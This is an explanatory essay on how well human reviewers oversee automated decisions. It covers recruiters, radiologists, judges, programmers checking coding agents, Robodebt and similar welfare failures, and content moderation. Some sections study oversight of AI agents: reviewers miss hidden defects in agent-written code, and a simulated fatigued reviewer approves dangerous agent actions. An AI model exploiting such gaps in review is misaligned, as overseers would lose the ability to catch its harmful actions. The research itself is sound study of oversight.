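Automation bias can lower d even when errors are common, because the reviewer has seen the software's answer and overlooks the evidence against it. Reviewers can also accept that answer deliberately, to save effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either rely on the software's assessment of a candidate or work to find out the truth. Suppose the recruiter thinks this work is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the software leaves a 25% chance of error, the recruiter checks every candidate and, in the model, always gets the right answer. If better software leaves an 8% chance, the recruiter stops checking and makes eight mistakes per 100 candidates, so the software would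 have to be nearly perfect to make up for the lost effort.

Dell’Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each had to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included test scores, so the right answers were known. Dell’Acqua randomly gave the recruiters either no software or a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. These are the approximate results for the other 32, without 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

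| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The quality of the software clearly affected effort, with recruiters using the 75% tool spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those using the 85% tool. The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance, and the gap was borderline significant only on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence.

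Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more damaging comparison. Recruiters with the 85% tool could have got 85% of decisions right by accepting every recommendation, but they got only 74%. They rejected about 26 recommendations in every 100. For both figures to hold, they must have corrected about 8 of the tool's 15 mistakes and reversed about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. They caught half of the errors, which is respectable, but their f was over 20%. (This split is rough because it combines two regression estimates. The same calculation for the 75% tool gives an implausibly high catch rate.)

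Collins would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins also points out that the instructions used different words as well as different numbers to describe the two tools, so it's unclear what made recruiters work harder with the worse tool.

More experienced recruiters were readier to depart from the software's advice, which helped them with the 75% tool but hurt them with a better one. They also could add little that the tools lacked, because engineers had built the tools from the same survey that supplied the applications. A recruiter who can interview a candidate or call a former employer has more to add.

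### Radiologists who misjudge a second opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals with extra information would do better. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

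The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of its estimates and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But giving radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They did consider those estimates, since their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer per case. Giving them clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

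The average combines opposite effects. High-confidence AI estimates made radiologists more accurate, while low-confidence estimates made them less accurate. The estimates also improved accuracy when radiologists had been uncertain and reduced it when they had been confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, in which people give the software's prediction too little weight relative to their own. The other is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 80%, and the AI also estimates 80%. Together, the two estimates would justify about 94% if the AI had used separate evidence, but still only 80% if it relied on the same shadow. In the researchers' model, people who only underweight the AI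 still benefit from it, while those who count the same evidence twice can end up worse off than with no AI.

The researchers conclude that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This would also save money, because nobody would read the cases the AI handled. But the conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and longer training might teach them to use it better. If they combined the information correctly, a hospital would do best to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI, according to the same analysis.

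### Judges and risk scores

In some US courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a software estimate of the risk that the defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines such decisions made in one city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a 2024 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

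No one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, and about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Most judges made overrides that were no better than random.

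The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges said they focused on things it did not consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. Unlike the stronger judges, they were also influenced by unrelated cases. After they heard about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points.

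The comparison counts only misconduct, but judges have to consider other things too. A judge might release a risky defendant because detention would leave a child without a parent, and any resulting misconduct would count as evidence of a bad override. But such considerations can hardly explain why a judge would become stricter after hearing an unrelated case.

Risk scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. In experiments with online volunteers, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that people predicted misconduct less accurately than a risk score, even when they could see the score. They also couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score raised their estimates of risk for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

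In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. In the loan task, the risk score made participants more cautious about any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. An agency that measured only the accuracy of their predictions would have missed this. The participants were not officials, who might respond differently.

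However, professional judges do respond to recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to it if someone released on its advice reoffends. This resembles the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, so some apparent automation bias may be self-protection.

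### Hotline workers who resisted faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in a tool used by a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports the county should investigate, and since 2016 the tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, it miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown.

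The workers' decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. If the county had automated the decision, no one could have rejected a faulty score before it affected a family.

This was not a randomised experiment, and a recalculated score doesn't show what was happening to a child. The workers may not have noticed the software fault. If they gave some weight to their own reading of each case, they would have departed more often from scores that didn't fit it, and that would still have protected some families.

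The hotline workers had information that the recruiters lacked. They had heard the caller's allegations, which were not included in the score, and could look at the family's records themselves. The best judges also used facts that the algorithm left out, and radiologists improved when they received clinical histories. These studies suggest that reviewers add most when they have relevant information that the software doesn't use. If so, an organisation that gives reviewers only the software's summary pays for their work but removes their main advantage.

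### Programmers checking AI-written code

Two experiments from 2026 tested people who check the work of more recent AI. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a statement that a computer can test while a program runs, such as "the resulting list is sorted". The programmers judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function did.

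They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. In the rule above, d was 49% and f was 26%, so acting on every judgement would reduce errors only if more than about 35% of the assertions were wrong to begin with.

Plain-English explanations, also written by AI, did not help overall. Programmers judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none. Reviewers who receive a software-written summary of a medical file could face the same problem.

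Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each participant completed six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

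Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have found the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have.

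| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. An organisation that logged only whether reviewers had run a test would have recorded a check in nearly every case. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they fixed the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

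Skill and feedback both seem to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

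It is unclear whether working programmers would do better or worse. A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss more if defects were rarer. But some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and a programmer responsible for a real product has more reason to look closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers can also start supervising an agent before it writes any code, during configuration and planning.

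### When a tiring reviewer gets every case

These experiments gave people a fixed set of cases, but an organisation can choose how many cases to send to reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks actions proposed by coding agents. Turan assumed that the reviewer becomes less reliable as the cases add up, and did not measure fatigue in real people.

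The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called its capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 35th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan used AI to score 125 actions for risk and varied the threshold for sending actions to the reviewer, so that the reviewer received anywhere from a few to all of them.

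| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software sends the reviewer too few actions, it approves dangerous ones itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer uses up attention on harmless actions and then approves dangerous ones. For all three reviewers, sending every action was worse than the best middle setting. The overall miss rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions.

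The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way. If reviewers tired more slowly, or recovered during breaks, the safest share would be higher. The table is also weaker support for cutting costs than it first appears. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 while still sending everything cuts the share missed from 57% to 39%. Shortening the queue alone cuts it to 42% at best, and doing both cuts it to 22%.

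### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that an organisation can safely cut human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

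Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed after that screening but before the next scheduled one in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

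| Result | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 93 | 82 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. In the rule at the start, d rose and f barely changed.

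The comparison group makes these figures persuasive. Without it, the extra cancers might have reflected an older group of women or better X-ray machines. Chance alone decided which procedure each woman got, so the two groups should have been alike in age and equipment.

The researchers also measured the harm that fewer readings might cause. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings and may have been missed by the radiologists or grown quickly afterwards. If the second reader had been catching many cancers that the new procedure missed, interval cancers should have risen in the AI group. There were 82 in that group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did rule out a substantial increase, which was its purpose. U.S. Bank, by contrast, stopped testing below its alert limits when the tests kept finding suspicious activity.

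At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing many second readings but did not test removing radiologists entirely. It also kept two readers for the images most likely to show cancer, where cancers may be easier to notice because they are less rare.

MASAI and the chest X-ray experiment reached different results partly because they tested different things. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's estimates and measured whether their judgements improved. MASAI also used the AI to decide which images needed a second reader, and it involved a different disease, different software and different radiologists. Its results can't be used to separate the benefit of the AI's marks from the effect of changing which images got a second reader. MASAI tested one company's software in one country, so a clinic with other software or less experienced radiologists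 could get worse results. Some of the extra cancers it detected may also have been slow-growing and would never have harmed the women.

The researchers could report the reduction in readings in 2023, but they had to follow the women for two years after screening and did not have the full results on interval cancers until 2026. A hospital judging the change by its first year's budget would have seen the saving long before it could know whether radiologists were missing more cancers.

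## Benefits agencies that took caseworkers out

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and Indiana took far more work away from their staff than the MASAI trial took from radiologists, without a comparable test. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit or demands a debt gains financially until someone successfully objects, as does an insurer that wrongly denies a claim.

### The check that Robodebt replaced

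Australia pays income support to people who are out of work, studying or unable to work, and the amount depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared those reports with the annual totals that employers gave the tax office. Before 2015, it gave about 20,000 of the most serious mismatches a year to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department decided whether to demand money back only after these checks.

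This account comes from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme that replaced these checks. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. By 2015 the department had identified 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, which would have taken officers about 43 years to check at the old pace. That May the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by having software work through the mismatches.

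The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It worked in four steps:

1. Software compared the income an employer had reported for the year with what the recipient had declared.
2. DHS sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain any difference online. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letter.
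3. If the recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the annual total without giving more detail, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year, or 26 fortnights.
4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the software counted an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.

Previously an officer had to find evidence of a debt, but now recipients had to disprove one, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Many had moved house and never saw the letter.

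### A debt from uneven earnings

Suppose Leah is unemployed from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In January she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works until the tax year ends in June. Assume that recipients can earn A$400 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and that it then falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. (Leah and these rates are invented.) She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

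Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging gives:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | None claimed |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$300 | None |

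Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$3,900, and the penalty raises the demand to A$4,290. If Leah had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have given her true debt. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on income support have irregular work. A compliance officer with Leah's payslips would have seen that she started work in January.

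### The warnings and the end

The department had evidence against averaging before it launched the scheme. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of the amounts differed, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

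About 60% of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Since averaging was the default for people who didn't reply, most debts would probably be wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017.

By then newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. DSS officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the 2014 legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally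 misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence.

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

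Robodebt also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme delivered about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. Part of the cost was staff, because the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

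Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and increase revenue. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the time of the launch.

Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a case that a federal appeals court considered in 2019, alleged that when records about a person conflicted, MiDAS could send them a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. The claimants said that if the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. They also said MiDAS spread a person's earnings over a three-month period, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

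After Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review, the state re-examined some of the fraud findings from the system's first two years. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 findings and decided that 20,965 of those reviewed, or 93%, were not fraud. That rate may not apply to the other 31,206 findings, but even if all of them were correct, 39% of the total would have been wrong.

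A wider review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people were penalized for fraud and did not appeal. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and promised $20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A reversal removed only the finding of fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. In many cases the agency had not yet collected any money. Earlier that year, it had owed refunds in only 13% of reversed cases, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

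In 2015 Michigan changed its policy on automatic fraud findings and put employees back in charge of them. The state also replaced the director of its Unemployment Insurance Agency and said in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had made "comprehensive changes" to correct the problems. Claimants won a $20 million settlement in 2024, after waiting nearly nine years.

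### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion with a group of companies led by IBM. They were hired to modernise how people applied for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, describes the results in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Under the old system, a local caseworker was responsible for a family's application from beginning to end. Under the new one, people applied online or by phone and sent their documents to a central scanning office. Whichever call-centre worker was free took the next task in the queue, so no one was responsible for the whole application. About 1,500 state employees moved to one of the contractors.

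If a document went missing or a form lacked a signature, the applicant could be refused for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". A caseworker who knew the family might have phoned to ask for the missing item. The refusal notices often didn't identify it, and in 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court held in *Perdue v. Gargano* that such notices violated applicants' right to due process.

Indiana refused about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, according to Eubanks. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because a recession led more people to apply. IBM also blamed its poor performance on the recession and on floods in 2008. The state cancelled the contract in October 2009, less than three years after signing it, and introduced a "hybrid" system that kept some of the technology but gave local staff a larger role again. The state and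 IBM sued each other, and the courts eventually found that IBM had materially breached the contract.

### Bad rules and missing caseworkers

Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of people from Robodebt a key factor in the harm the scheme caused. But Leah's false debt came from the averaging rule, and a caseworker who applied that rule by hand would have sent her the same bill. Staff involvement varied across several versions of the scheme, which helps to separate the effect of removing people from the effect of the rule.

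| Period | Who did the work | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Compliance officers | Rare, and often with the recipient's agreement |
| From July 2015 | Compliance officers, relying on tax office data if nobody replied | Rose dramatically |
| From September 2016 | Mostly software | 76% of people processed by late January 2017 had averaged debts |
| 2017 to 2019 | Software, with a manual step before averaging | 52% to 66% of debts |

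The last two rows aren't strictly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts debts. Still, the table shows that having staff in the process did not prevent the harm. Use of averaging rose in 2015 while officers still handled the cases, and it remained common after the department added a manual step in 2017. Staff could do little about errors they noticed. A whistle-blower said officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence the department already held, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check.

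Removing staff did harm in two other ways. Officers had previously obtained the payslips that made averaging unnecessary, and now recipients had to obtain them themselves. Staff time had also limited how many people a bad rule could affect. The automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak, while staff had handled 20,000 files a year. At the earlier rate, the department would have needed about 19 years to reach the 381,000 people who eventually received refunds.

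Better data might have prevented most of the errors without more caseworkers. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff. With those figures, software could detect that Leah earned nothing before January. Caseworkers would still need to resolve cases where pay periods and benefit fortnights overlap, but they would have far fewer cases to resolve.

Michigan offers a more direct comparison. Robert Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), reports that the agency's wider review reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. If the two groups of cases were alike, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, though 44% is still appalling. But the groups may have differed, since the agency did not assign cases to people at random.

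Some of Michigan's errors also came from faulty data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major fault in how MiDAS imported information, which often left it without facts it needed to determine fraud. An employee with the same incomplete record could have made the same mistake, but with enough time could have phoned the claimant instead.

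Indiana is the clearest case of harm from losing caseworkers, because the companies mainly changed how applications were handled, not who qualified. Even there, some of the harm came from refusing people over a missing page, and an agency without caseworkers could still have told its call centres to ask for the page first.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia's government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed both recommendations as "ongoing". In November 2025, the government began using an algorithm to decide how much home care to fund for older people.

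An assessor, who may visit or phone, records the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department calls this a set of published rules, not artificial intelligence. A May 2025 guide allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, but the version that went live did not let them change it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry they had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget. The guide was therefore out of date when it appeared. The timing suggests cost may have played a part, but doesn't prove it. A fixed rule also treats people in different regions more consistently.

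Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argues in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that an appeal doesn't solve the problem because a reviewer, even at the independent tribunal, can only order another assessment and have the system decide again. Emails published in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) support part of this criticism. In them, officials explain that a human "assessment delegate" makes the legal decision on the funding level but must follow the method that the rules prescribe. The emails concern the first decision and do not establish what a tribunal can do.

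A delegate formally makes the decision but has no power to depart from the algorithm's result, so the delegate's signature is not human review of the funding level, whatever its legal status. People do still influence the information the algorithm uses. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it.

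The reply is accurate but doesn't answer the objection, because an assessor may record everything correctly and still see that the result is wrong. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that some people have been assessed as needing less support than they already received. The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which helps if they entered something incorrectly. Otherwise, they can change the result only by changing a correct answer, as some Polish counsellors did, and the department then loses an accurate record of the person's needs and of the assessor's disagreement.

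There is also a new procedure for escalating disputed cases, but Liao, who writes about aged care, notes that it does not allow a full override. In June 2026 the opposition's Anne Ruston championed a bill to restore the full override, according to HelloCare (2026). The department could find out how often the tool is wrong by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen and having independent clinicians judge a sample of the disagreements.

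### Medicaid before the 2027 work requirements

American states are about to make many more automated decisions about health insurance. From January 1, 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or do similar activities for at least 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this requirement will leave 5.3 million people uninsured by 2034. Some of them will meet the requirement but fail to prove it. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) warns that paperwork and administrative errors could put millions more at risk, depending on how states apply the law.

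Much of this work will run on systems with a record of mistakes. The consulting firm Deloitte has eligibility contracts in 25 states, which had 53 million Medicaid enrollees in April 2023, according to The Texas Tribune. KFF Health News found that errors in Deloitte-run systems had deprived eligible people of benefits. In October 2025, senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors about such failures. Kenneth Smith, a Deloitte executive, had replied to earlier criticism that "they're not Deloitte systems", because states own them and decide on the policies and processes. That may be true of the contracts, but it allows the state and Deloitte to blame each other when an error affects an enrollee.

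States have a financial reason to tolerate some wrongful terminations, because they save money whether or not the person who loses coverage was entitled to it. Wisconsin officials estimate that about 63,000 adults could lose coverage, which would save $532.6 million in Medicaid spending in a year, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. That is about $8,450 a person, though the state would keep only part of the savings because the federal government shares the cost of Medicaid.

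More caseworkers could help people who have trouble with the forms, but more automation could reduce the number of people who have to fill them in. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that success depends on checking eligibility from data that states already hold, such as wage records, without asking the enrollee. It also wants states to use medical claims, wherever possible, to identify people who are too ill to work. The 2025 law similarly directs states to use available information where possible, and gives people 30 days to respond if the state cannot confirm that they comply.

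Robodebt also used existing data and gave people a chance to reply. If wage records show enough work, a state can safely renew someone's coverage without human review. But if they show no wages, the person may be self-employed, caring for a relative or ill, and treating the gap as proof of ineligibility would repeat Robodebt's mistake. In March 2026, state officials told KFF that they still needed federal guidance on caregiver exemptions, including which records they could use and whether they could accept a person's own word when no records existed (*An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, 2026). Most states planned to start on January 1, as the law requires, and three planned to start earlier.

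## Platforms that replaced content moderators

Online platforms handle far more cases than Robodebt did. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, about two million a day (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). No platform could pay people to make every decision on that scale, so software makes most of them. Content moderators decide some of the harder cases and correct the software's mistakes. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have both been cutting moderators.

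### How a post reaches a moderator

Platforms usually consider removing a post only after it is public, when a user reports it or software predicts that it breaks the rules. YouTube says that in most cases its software only flags a video, and a trained reviewer evaluates it before the company acts. The reviewer can remove the video, restrict it to adults, or leave it up because it has a purpose such as education or art. If the uploader appeals, a person reviews it again.

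When software removes a video by itself, a person examines it only if the uploader appeals. A harmful video that neither software nor viewers flag stays up without anyone examining it.

Meta also leaves some reports entirely to software. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that the company considers how likely a post is to be a serious threat and how many people are likely to see it. This directs review time to the posts that could do the most harm, but Meta declined to say how many reports get no human review.

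### What quotas reward

Employers can set moderators targets for time per case and accuracy. Auditors measure accuracy by deciding a sample of a moderator's cases again and counting how often they reach the same decision. A hypothetical contractor that demands 95% accuracy and 400 decisions in a seven-hour shift allows 63 seconds for each decision. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) said that the job means sitting through a whole video and finding "exactly where a policy is violated". Watching a three-minute video in full takes the time allowed for almost three decisions, so a moderator who has fallen behind will be tempted to skip through it.

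The accuracy target may not stop moderators from approving posts without looking at them. If only 4% of the posts in the queue break the rules, a moderator who approves everything is 96% accurate and meets the target. Auditors would notice if they measured accuracy separately for posts that break the rules, because this moderator would score zero on those.

In 2022 journalists found that staff in Colombia at Teleperformance, a contractor that moderates for TikTok, faced "demanding or impossible performance targets", pay deductions and extensive surveillance, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't measure how many decisions the pressure changed. Frakes and Wasserman could measure that for patent examiners, and found that examiners with less time made more of the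 decisions that took the least work. Leaving a video up takes the least work for a moderator who would otherwise have to name the broken rule and find the exact moment it was broken. Where removal takes a single click, removing the video may take less work than leaving it up.

### YouTube without its reviewers in 2020

In spring 2020 the pandemic kept some of YouTube's 10,000 moderators from working. Their absence is the closest thing to a natural experiment on removing moderators, because it was unrelated to YouTube's budget or its confidence in the software.

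YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company let its software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some of them would break no rule. YouTube could have limited the software's flags to the number that the remaining reviewers could handle, much as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps. That would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

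| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

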